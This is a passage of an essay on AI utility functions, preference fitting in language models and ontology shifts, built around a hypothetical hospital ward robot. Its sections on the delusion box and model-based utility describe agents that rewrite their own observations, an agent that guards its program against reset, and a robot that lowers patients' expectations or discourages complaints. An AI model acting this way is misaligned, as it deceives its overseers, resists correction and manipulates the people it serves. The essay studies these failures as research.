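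*Psychopaths and blame* argues in reply that telling the prisoners how many acts belonged in each group made the task easier. It reports that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers, which would make sense if clever prisoners had picked up how other people use moral words. Prisoners who scored higher on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist, which covers traits such as callousness and lack of guilt, did somewhat worse, a difference that the total score hides. The paper suggests that people use their own moral sense when they can't work out the answer in other ways, and that a lack of feeling shows in those cases.

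Aharoni's study is much larger than Blair's and controls better for prisoners trying to make a good impression, so it is hard to maintain that psychopathic people have no grasp of the distinction. But the two studies don't show whether people need feeling to grasp it. Psychopathic people have weaker moral emotions than others but still have some feeling, and Véliz can say that this is enough for a partial understanding. She cites evidence that the more pain they can tolerate, the more callous they tend to be.

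The task may also measure less than it appears to. *Psychopaths and blame* points out that any concept is in a way independent of authority if it applies because of certain underlying facts. A head teacher can't make burnt toast unburnt by announcing that it is fine, yet "burnt" is not a moral word. If the ward robot insists that a reply would be deceptive whatever the manager says, it may have grasped only that deception depends on what the patient is led to believe. The prisoners' explanations are more informative here than their classifications, because someone can sort the acts correctly and never mention the person who gets hurt.

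## What a utility function means to the system that maximises it

The ward robot that maximises well-being doesn't have to refer to the person who gets hurt either, because it only compares numbers. Decision theorists have worked out exactly how much we can infer from such numbers about an agent that maximises them.

### The representation theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the central result in 1947. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. An example is a 70 per cent chance that the doctor comes at noon and a 30 per cent chance that she doesn't. A certain outcome counts as a lottery in which that outcome has a probability of 1. The theorem applies to any agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms, for all lotteries L, M and N:

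- Completeness: the agent prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, it ranks L at least as high as N.
- Continuity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, there is a probability p at which it is indifferent between M and a lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise.
- Independence: it prefers L to M exactly when it prefers "L with probability p, otherwise N" to "M with probability p, otherwise N", for any p above 0.

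For every such agent there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome, so that

the agent prefers L to M if and only if E[u(L)] > E[u(M)].

Here E[u(L)] is the expected utility of L, the probability-weighted sum of its outcomes' utilities. Conversely, anything that maximises the expectation of some u satisfies the axioms. If u fits an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does.

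The proof includes a method for finding the numbers. We assign 0 to the agent's worst outcome and 1 to its best. For an outcome B in between, u(B) is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

Suppose the robot's preferences concern three things that could happen to the patient whose scan was not clear.

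| Outcome | u | 2u + 10 |
|---|---|---|
| She goes home without hearing the result | 0 | 10 |
| The robot tells her now | 1 | 12 |
| The doctor tells her at noon | 3 | 16 |

If the robot waits, the doctor comes with probability p, and otherwise the patient goes home without hearing. By the first column, waiting is worth 3p and telling her now is worth 1, so the robot waits if p is more than 1/3. By the second column, waiting is worth 16p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 6p, and telling her now is worth 12, so the robot again waits if p is more than 1/3. The two columns lead to the same choice between any other lotteries too, because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, which makes its expected value in the second column 10 more than twice its expected value in the first.

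The ratio between two utilities depends on the choice of scale. Hearing from the doctor scores three times as high as hearing from the robot in the first column, but only a third higher in the second. In both columns, the step from the middle outcome to the best is twice as large as the step from the worst to the middle, but this only restates where the robot becomes indifferent. Squaring the first column gives 0, 1 and 9, which keeps the order but describes a different agent, one that would wait for the doctor even if the chance of her coming were only 1 in 8.

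So the numbers record what the robot prefers and how much risk it accepts to get it. Nothing about the number 3 concerns doctors. Whatever the utility function is about has to come from whatever connects its entries to a doctor and a patient, and that is the grounding problem again. (The world may also turn out to contain nothing that fits an entry, which is a further difficulty.)

### Utility and well-being

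Jeremy Bentham and later utilitarians used "utility" to mean happiness or well-being. A nurse who gives up her holiday to sit with a dying patient may maximise her utility in the decision theorist's sense while reducing it in Bentham's. The theorem also doesn't restrict what the outcomes are. A robot that always prefers more revenue can satisfy the axioms just as well as one that prefers healthy patients, and it might record every invoice perfectly without representing how anyone feels.

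Even a robot that was supposed to make patients better off couldn't simply add up their utilities. Suppose two patients want the bed by the window. Each has a utility of 0 without it, but with it the first patient's utility is 1 and the second's is 2. The total is higher if the second patient gets the bed. But multiplying the first patient's utilities by 5 gives numbers that describe her preferences equally well, and with those numbers the total is higher if she gets it. To compare how much each would gain, the robot needs information that neither patient's preferences contain.

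Some researchers had proposed building moral machines on consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their consequences. In reply, *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) partially classified these theories and discussed numerous "free variables" on which people's intuitions conflict. For the ward robot, one choice is whether a patient's utility is her pleasure or her getting what she wants. These differ if she wants the truth about her scan but will be miserable once she has it. Another choice is whether to maximise total or average well-being on the ward. Admitting one more patient, who will be fairly comfortable, can raise the total but lower the average. Two engineers could choose differently and both correctly say that their robots maximise utility. Shulman and colleagues concluded that machine ethics would have to draw on moral psychology, which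 studies how people make moral judgements.

### A summary of choices or a cause of them

The theorem proves that a utility function exists, but leaves open whether anything inside the agent corresponds to it. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) describes two answers. Suppose Franz leaves his office for Starbucks, and an economist explains the trip by Franz's preference for coffee and his belief that there is none in the office. For a behaviourist, the preference only redescribes a pattern in Franz's behaviour. For a mentalist, it is a real state of Franz that helps to explain his trip, though we can't observe it directly, much as physicists can't directly observe an electron.

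Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended an especially strict behaviourism in 2008 under the name "mindless economics". They held that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that scientists often use their evidence to learn about something else, as archaeologists use pots and pans to learn how people lived. They add that the evidence available to a science grows, as it did when microscopes improved, so economists have no good reason to exclude what people say or what goes on in their brains. Their reply is even stronger for machines, because engineers can record every number in a running program.

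Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that we can't use the representation theorem to find out what anyone actually believes or desires. We can represent a bank machine as a human teller who never tires, but it isn't one. In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility and acts to keep Irene Adler safe. A blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires, so he wants her in danger, but his dispositions to act don't change and he goes on protecting her. The theorem still assigns him his old desires because it depends only on his preferences, which Meacham and Weisberg understand as dispositions to act.

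They argue that anyone who says no mind could be in such a state is adding an assumption about psychology that isn't part of the theorem. Engineers could easily put a robot in this state. Suppose the engineers use a table of well-being scores to work out the best reply to each common question, and store the replies to save time. Later they replace the table with one for revenue but forget to update the stored replies. The robot's choices still fit the well-being function, although the only utility function in its memory is now about revenue.

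A behaviourist would say that the robot maximises well-being. A mentalist would do better to say that the robot currently prefers neither well-being nor money, and has only a list of replies left over from an earlier calculation. The mentalist would be wrong to say that it really prefers money, because the new table doesn't affect anything it does.

How deep this disagreement goes is also disputed. Many mentalists are functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues against Dietrich and List that functionalist hypotheses reduce to hypotheses about which inputs produce which outputs. That seems partly right. The robot with stored answers and a robot that calculates afresh may give the same replies all week, but they would behave differently if someone edited their tables. This difference is also a fact about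 inputs and outputs, but an observer who only listened to the robots' conversations with patients would not discover it.

For a behaviourist, a system's utility function describes its choices, much as average speed describes a car's journey, and the system need not have any access to it. "Understanding one's utility" could then mean little more than correctly predicting and describing one's own choices. If the robot has an internal state that ranks outcomes and guides its choices, a mentalist can also ask whether the part labelled "the patient is well" responds to patients being well, and whether the robot grasps why anyone would want that. A mentalist can also make sense of a system that is mistaken about its own preferences.

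### Written, trained and ascribed utilities

The ward robot has a utility function because engineers wrote one into its program. According to *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, standard decision theory starts from preferences and constructs utilities from them, while a "naive" version starts from utilities. The naive version fits this robot, since its engineers supply the numbers and its preferences follow from them. The robot represents a utility in the sense that it stores a number for each option and compares the numbers to choose what to do. It can do this whether or not the numbers measure well-being, as the satisfaction forms showed.

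Reinforcement learning works differently, because the reward only shapes the system during training. Suppose the robot received a reward of 1 for each reply the staff approved and 0 for every other reply. When training ends, the engineers install the trained network on the ward without the training program. The network receives no more rewards, and it may contain nothing that represents them. It may have learned to represent and pursue something that usually accompanied approval, such as a calm patient. Or it may have learned a large set of habits that produce approved replies without comparing outcomes. The CoinRun agent, which often ran past the coin, shows that one can't infer a system's goal from its reward.

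Developers of language models often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then use its scores to train the language model. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues accept that these scores are a form of utility that guides the text a language model generates, but warn against confusing them with the language model's own values.

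Finally, an observer can ascribe a utility function to a system from its behaviour. Someone who sees a toaster stop whenever the bread is done can write down a function that gives "baked" a higher number than "burnt". The toaster needs only a switch that opens at a certain reading, so only the observer compares outcomes. An observer can find out whether a system represents the ascribed function by looking inside the system or testing whether the function predicts what it does in other situations.

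### Preferences between outcomes in language models

Mazeika and colleagues ascribed utilities of this kind to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked the models which of two states of the world they would prefer. A model could answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

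Because a model's answers can vary, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) in place of a single number. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the values that best fit the recorded choices, and the researchers then check them against choices left out of the fitting.

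The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples contained a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing at random would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

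Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, appeared to value one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States. A model may deny having such a preference if asked directly. On a behaviourist reading, a false denial would be a failure to understand its own utility.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted linear formulas that predicted an outcome's utility from the network's activity while it processed the outcome's description. In larger models, these formulas predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This is some evidence that the models represent how they will rank an outcome. As with the directions for moral foundations, though, a formula can extract information that the network contains but doesn't use.

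### Whether the preferences survive small changes

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. A better test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new choices. Someone who prefers outcome A to outcome B, and an improved version A+ to A, should also prefer A+ to B. The researchers turned each outcome they took from the earlier study into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable. They discarded unclear ladders, kept 100, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each.

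A model should choose a better rung over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse rung over that alternative. On average across 16 model configurations, this held without exception for only 59.5 per cent of the combinations of ladder and alternative, with results ranging from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. When the models compared two rungs directly, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time, so confusion about the ladders themselves doesn't explain the failures.

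Larger models did not reliably score higher. With reasoning switched off, the three versions of GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest, scored 25.3, 54.1 and 41.3 per cent. Letting them reason before answering raised these scores to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7.

The test is strict, because a fall from choosing a rung 50 per cent of the time to 48 per cent counts as a failure. Curves that moved in only one direction accounted for about 93 per cent of the variation in the models' choices, so most of the failures were probably small dips. But the test is also too lenient, because a model that chose every rung equally often would pass even though the improvements had no effect on its choices. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and its curves were also notably flat.

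If utility belongs to outcomes, rewording the options shouldn't change which one the system chooses. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes a test in which a model chooses between treatments for a deadly disease. One version of the prompt states that 100 people are saved, and another that 200 die. These are the same outcome if 300 people are ill.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, made an even smaller change: they swapped the order of the two options. They asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Each set of choices covered all 21 pairs of principles at one of six levels of severity and in one of the two orders, which gave 12 sets for each model and 60 in all. The researchers recorded the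 probability that a model gave to each answer and checked whether any ranking of the principles could account for a whole set.

| What the choices in a set had to fit | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed with a probability of at least 50 per cent on every pair | 36 |
| One ranking, followed with a probability of at least 90 per cent on every pair | 8 |
| A mixture of rankings, with the model drawing one at random for each choice | 13 |

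A model can meet the single-ranking requirement and still fail the mixture requirement. If it always judges x worse than y and y worse than z, the mixture requirement means that every ranking it draws must rank x as worse than z, so it must always judge x worse than z. If it did so only half the time, its judgments would fit the single ranking but not the mixture.

These results are more compatible with the low rate of cycles in the earlier study than they seem. Seven principles contain 35 triples, and a cycle in any of them rules out a consistent ranking of all seven, so if 1 per cent of triples were cyclic, as many as 35 per cent of the sets could lack a consistent ranking. The models were also far from choosing at random, since coin tosses would produce a consistent ranking of seven principles about once in 400 sets.

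More troubling, swapping the two situations changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, at 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one case Grok, a model from xAI, went from judging physical harm the worst violation to judging it the second least bad. A preference for whichever situation comes first could even produce a perfect ranking if the prompts listed the principles in a consistent sequence, and swapping the situations would then reverse that ranking. Passing the transitivity test therefore doesn't show that a model was weighing moral values. Wasson and colleagues likewise treat transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for such weighing.

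Mazeika and colleagues also noticed order effects, which they interpret as a model's way of expressing indifference when it has to pick an option. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Counting the constant "A" as a tie also made the fitted utilities more accurate. Indifference explains cases where two options are close, but it is a strained explanation of Grok's changed answers unless Grok was nearly indifferent between most of the violations in that set.

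Averaging can also produce a stable ranking where the individual results have none. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from their individual sets. Averaging over both orders is sensible if a model has a steady preference that the order only disturbs. If the order largely decides the answer, the average may describe a preference that the model never acts on. The researchers tested only models with reasoning switched off, so deliberation might make the rankings steadier.

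### Whether a preferred outcome works as an incentive

A mentalist would expect a state that ranks outcomes to affect other behaviour too, not only answers to questions about which outcome is better. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities by the earlier study's method, and these predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

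Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Telling the models directly how important it was to do well improved the results in 25 of the 28 combinations, which shows that they could write better.

The models may not have taken the sponsor's promise seriously. When the sponsor offered to fund something harmful, though, their entries got worse, winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against entries written with no sponsor, so they weren't simply ignoring what would happen if they won. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, and a model may react to a forbidden topic without weighing the result.

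## When the world does not match the terms of the utility function

The models in these experiments could read each outcome in a sentence, such as "You receive a kayak". An agent that acts in the world has to work out what has happened. The ward robot receives camera images, sounds and readings from monitors, and its program uses these to compute a number that it stores as the patient's well-being. The robot therefore maximises a function of variables inside itself. The number could rise while the patient gets worse, and the program would not detect the error.

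### An agent that controls what it sees

Suppose the engineers define the patient's well-being as the share of camera frames in which she is smiling. The robot can increase this share by bringing her medicine on time or by taping a photograph of a smiling woman over its lens.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied this kind of shortcut in a simple form. They gave idealised agents a "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. If oᵉ is what the surroundings send, the agent receives

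o = d(oᵉ),

where d is a program that the agent chooses as part of its action. At first d leaves everything unchanged. The agents have unlimited computing power, always take the action with the highest expected future utility, and have explored enough to be fairly sure that the box exists. They differ in what gives them utility.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
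| Reward-seeking | A reward between 0 and 1, which arrives as part of the observation | Sets the reward to 1 for good |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Produces the shortest series of observations that counts |
| Prediction-seeking | Correctly predicting its next observation | Produces a series that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many theories of its surroundings as possible | Mostly leaves it alone, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself |

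The reward-seeking agent assigns probability p to the box existing, and expects an average reward of r if the box exists but goes unused. Using the box is worth at least p per step, while not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), since no reward exceeds 1. The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds if r is 0.5. Ring and Orseau present these as arguments, not complete proofs.

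The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they no longer perceive their real surroundings. The reward-seeking agent can set its own reward and still observe everything else. Ring and Orseau also considered surroundings that can alter an agent's program. They argued that, under certain conditions, the best reward-seeking agent would then act exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its own program. A ward robot of this kind might watch the nurses closely, but only to check whether one was coming to reset it.

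Ring and Orseau concluded that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence, because it is the only one of the four that stays interested in the world. But a medical robot built this way would prefer unfamiliar symptoms to familiar ones and would have no reason to relieve either. The argument about reward also applies only to agents that plan to maximise reward, and cases of goal misgeneralisation show that a trained network may not do this.

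### Utility over an inferred state of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) looked for a remedy in how people care about things. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about their happiness whether or not he could see them. He therefore wanted to avoid anything that would mislead him about how they were doing.

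His agents compute utility in two steps. From its history h of actions and observations, the agent first picks the most probable model of its surroundings:

q₀ = the model q with the highest value of P(h | q) ρ(q),

where ρ(q) is how probable q was beforehand, with simpler models more probable. The model has hidden states that the agent can't observe directly. If z is one possible history of those states, the utility of h is

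u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) · u(h, z), added up over every z.

Suppose the only hidden state that matters is whether the patient is in pain, with a utility of 0 if she is and 1 if she isn't. If the robot's history makes it 80 per cent likely that she is not in pain, u(h) is 0.8. Taping a photograph of a smiling face over the lens would now be pointless. The history includes the robot's own actions, so the robot would not treat the face as evidence about the patient, and it would lose the images it needs to decide when to bring her medicine.

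Hibbard worked through two small examples. In one, a variable takes a new random value every four steps and keeps it in between, and the agent scores 1 whenever its choice matches the variable's next value. An agent that watches the variable is right three times out of four and has to guess the fourth time, so it averages 0.875. An agent that overwrites its observations can only guess, and averages 0.5. An agent that maximizes its score therefore leaves its observations alone. Hibbard acknowledged that two examples don't prove this for agents in general. If the world were fully predictable, an agent with an accurate model would have no reason to keep observing it.

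A more serious limit is that the engineers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can only describe the things the function refers to. Hibbard's example is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent must then find parts of its model that match "John Smith" and "healthy", and it may find no match or several. On the ward, "healthy" could match normal blood results or a lack of complaints, and a robot that chose the second might start discouraging complaints. The model also has to be accurate. In the note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard remarked that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair.

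An agent could also change the people whose judgements define success, instead of changing its own observations. If well-being means whatever patients say is good for them, the robot could talk them into expecting less. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposed evaluating outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at a different time. For instance, the robot might judge a patient's treatment by what she wanted when she arrived. It would then gain nothing by lowering her standards, but a patient who learns that she is dying may have good reasons to want something else.

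Hibbard also proved, under some assumptions, that an agent won't choose to rewrite its utility function, because it judges every possible change by the function it already has. But the function's meaning can still change as the agent learns, because a better model of the world may no longer contain the thing the function was about.

### Carrying a utility over to a new model

A model's ontology is the kinds of thing it includes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, and whose utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a model based on quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, because the agent can't plan until it finds a way to apply its old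 goal to its new model.

He proposed a solution for models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The method searches for a mapping φ from new states to old ones and a mapping ψ from old states to new ones. Both can divide a state between several others. A good pair makes these approximations as close as possible for every action:

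Tˣ(new) ≈ ψ Tˣ(old) φ  and  Tˣ(old) ≈ φ Tˣ(new) ψ

A(new) ≈ A(old) φ  and  A(old) ≈ A(new) ψ

One should be able to predict an action's effect in the new model by translating the situation into the old model, predicting the result there and translating it back. The observations should match too. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states that φ sends it to.

De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. The best mapping his program found matched the two ends with the old ends and divided the middle position almost equally, 0.503 to 0.496, between the two old middle positions. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other position had 0, so the agent should still go to the right-hand end.

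In a smaller example, the ward robot's old model has two states, "in pain" with a utility of 0 and "comfortable" with a utility of 1. Better sensors give the robot a model with three states.

| New state | Share sent to "in pain" | Share sent to "comfortable" | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild pain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Comfort | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The utility of mild pain is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. By the representation theorem, the robot is now indifferent between certain mild pain and a coin toss between severe pain and comfort. Most patients would probably choose the mild pain. The mapping gives 0.5 because mild pain behaves like a mixture of the two old states, for example in how it responds to painkillers, but that similarity doesn't measure how bad mild pain is.

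The method is harder to apply when an old state turns out to be two things. Suppose the robot learns that what it called "pain" consists of a signal in the nerves and a feeling of distress. These usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. Under a general anaesthetic, a patient's nerves still respond to the surgeon's knife although she feels nothing. A patient who has lost a foot may still feel pain in it, although it can send no signal. The new model therefore has four states, and there are two obvious ways to carry the utilities over.

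| New state | Utility if the signal mattered | Utility if the distress mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and distress | 0 | 0 |
| Signal only | 0 | 1 |
| Distress only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that, in the robot's model, the two mixed states lead to the same observations and respond in the same way to everything the robot can do. Exchanging them then leaves every probability in the model unchanged, so the mapping that favours the signal fits exactly as well as the one that favours the distress. De Blanc required that the labels on the states make no difference, so his method can't choose between the two mappings. It might divide both states equally and give each 0.5, which would be wrong whether the signal or the distress mattered.

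In practice the states would behave differently, so one mapping would fit better, but it could easily be the wrong one. If the old model recognised pain mainly by a racing pulse, the anaesthetised patient might fit "in pain" better than a woman who is awake and quietly distressed. The robot would then treat the patient who feels nothing. We know that the woman's distress matters because we know why people want to avoid pain, and a table of probabilities doesn't include that reason.

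De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hoped it would lead others to work on the subject. He also wanted researchers to find out how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

### The diamond maximiser

Pain is a difficult case because people disagree about what it is. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) uses a goal with a much clearer definition to show that the problem would remain. The task is to specify an agent that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given as much computing power as it could use. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.

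The related article *ontology identification* describes hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not what is inside them. They build an agent that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms, in which carbon is type 6, and they have it measure diamond by counting type-6 atoms bound to four others. Real atoms have parts, but the agent can't conclude this from evidence of nuclear and quantum physics. The simplest explanation it can consider is that an enormous computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, and it isn't clear what that would lead it to do in ours.

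A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. The article treats a general formula for this step as an open problem and discusses several partial proposals:

- Restrict the agent to models that use a language of objects and causes, so that programmers can find the category "diamond" inside them. An arbitrary program that predicts camera images may store its picture of the world in a form that nobody can read.
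- Identify diamond by its structure, such as a repeating arrangement in which each unit joins four others like it, and repeat the search whenever the model changes.
- Identify diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. But pictures can have other causes, and the agent might attach its goal to those.
- Have the agent ask its programmers in unclear cases. It must then be able to find the programmers in its new model, where they may no longer appear as people.

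Even with one of these, some cases would require a decision. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and the old goal doesn't determine whether it counts. The article compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, whose minds have some of the same parts as human minds. Answering that question takes a view about which parts matter, in addition to facts about brains.

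An ordinary software update could confuse the ward robot, though new physics is unlikely to. According to the article, the problem is likely to arise as soon as an agent finds a more efficient way to represent the same things, long before any discovery in physics. If an engineer had attached the utility function to one part of the robot's network, that part might do something else after retraining.

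### Values that refer to another agent's model

So far the goal and the model have belonged to the same agent. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* considers a machine that is supposed to serve a person's values. He starts from the fact that people care about latent variables, which a model includes to explain observations but nobody observes directly. We see light and hear sounds, and infer trees, cars and other people with feelings. We care about how these things really are, not just about our estimates of them. For example, someone who wants a missing friend to be happy may never find out whether the friend is happy.

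Wentworth imagines an AI system that learns what a person wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. Genocide is taking place in some of these worlds, but she notices it only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The system learns that she dislikes worlds in which the news reports mass killings, and concludes that the news should not report them. Asking her to rank the system's actions instead would help only if she could foresee their effects.

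A person may also care about something that doesn't exist. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. On the ward, a widow might ask the robot to leave the chair by her bed empty because she believes her late husband sits there at night. The robot can easily do this, but she wants it for his sake, and in the robot's model he no longer exists to benefit from it. The robot could use her model of the world, which may lead it to make false predictions, or its own, in which part of what she values is undefined.

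She would probably deny that her real concern is her own comfort, which both models contain. If that were her concern, the robot could move the chair whenever she was asleep. It might be better to ask how she would want people who don't share her belief to treat such a wish. People have some practice at this, since families often keep promises to the dead without agreeing about whether the dead can know.

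### Whether capable learners arrive at the same concepts

Wentworth points out that even an alien with a very different picture of the world could notice that examining one tree gives information about others, and so might arrive at the concept of a tree. If capable learners generally settle on the same concepts, most of what people value will have a counterpart in a machine's model, though ghosts may be an exception.

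Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when such a counterpart must exist. Suppose a nurse and a robot make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, and each explains the connection between them with a latent variable of their own. Once we know the value of either latent variable, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. The theorem states that the nurse's variable Λ is certain to be a function of the robot's, whatever the robot's is, if and only if

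Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

for some functions f₁ and f₂, so that either observable alone is enough to work out Λ.

Temperature comes close to meeting this condition. If X₁ and X₂ are two separate parts of a gas in equilibrium, measuring either one gives almost exactly the same temperature. Once we know the temperature, measuring the molecules in one part gives us almost no further information about those in the other. Temperature is therefore information that the two parts share. Any latent variable the robot uses must contain all the information they share, so the temperature can be recovered from it. The condition is also necessary, because the robot could use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent variable, so the nurse can be sure of a translation only if her variable can be worked out from each of them. Wentworth and Lorell showed that the theorem still holds approximately when its conditions hold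 only approximately.

The theorem is less helpful for pain. Let X₁ be what the patient says and X₂ her pulse and expression. Some patients hide their pain, so what they say doesn't reveal it. Fear can also produce both complaints and a racing pulse, so pain doesn't explain the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. The robot may still have a concept that matches the nurse's, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for these observations. It is even harder to think of two sets of observations that would each show on its own that a lie was wrong.

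Other researchers have looked for convergence by comparing neural networks. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they represent the same data in increasingly similar ways, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", including in comparisons with the human brain, but finds no agreement on what the networks are converging to.

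Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of this similarity comes from how researchers measure it. Larger networks describe each item with more numbers, and on many measures this raises the similarity that two unrelated networks would show by chance. They also tend to have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so two 12-layer networks have 144 chances of a good match and two 30-layer networks have 900.

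To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one network, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The trend towards a shared overall arrangement then largely disappeared. The networks still tended to place the same items close together, but the distances between those items differed from network to network.

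Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that correcting the best match over many layers could itself remove the trend, so networks may still be converging on an overall arrangement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that kept the trend compare different things from those that lost it, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. Agreement about neighbours therefore currently has better support than agreement about the overall arrangement.

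Even full agreement would not fully solve the robot's problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that without some account of what determines the content of a representation, researchers may mistake spurious correlations for convergence on reality. Two networks could both place the anaesthetised patient next to patients in pain because their descriptions are so similar, but that would not settle whether she is in pain. The networks in such comparisons have also often learned from similar data, which earlier researchers gave as one reason for their similarity. A machine with very different sensors and training might have different concepts.

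### Keeping track of well-being and understanding it

If engineers solved all of these problems, the robot's variable for well-being would track how patients were actually doing, even if someone covered its camera or replaced its model, and it would match what patients themselves cared about. This would solve much of Harnad's problem for the word "well-being". It is far more than the toaster has, and most of what a hospital would want from the robot. But it might still be only very reliable tracking, since a robot could keep the variable accurate without grasping why anyone's well-being matters.

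*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a puzzle about doing this automatically. Suppose a system learns only from people's answers to factual questions, then correctly extends their concepts to a situation that nobody foresaw. If the correct extension depends on what people value, where did the system learn about their values? Part of the answer may be that factual answers already reflect them. Nurses don't record anaesthetised patients as being in pain, because they care about what patients feel. A system that learned from such records could learn the distinction without anyone stating it, but only where people had already made it.

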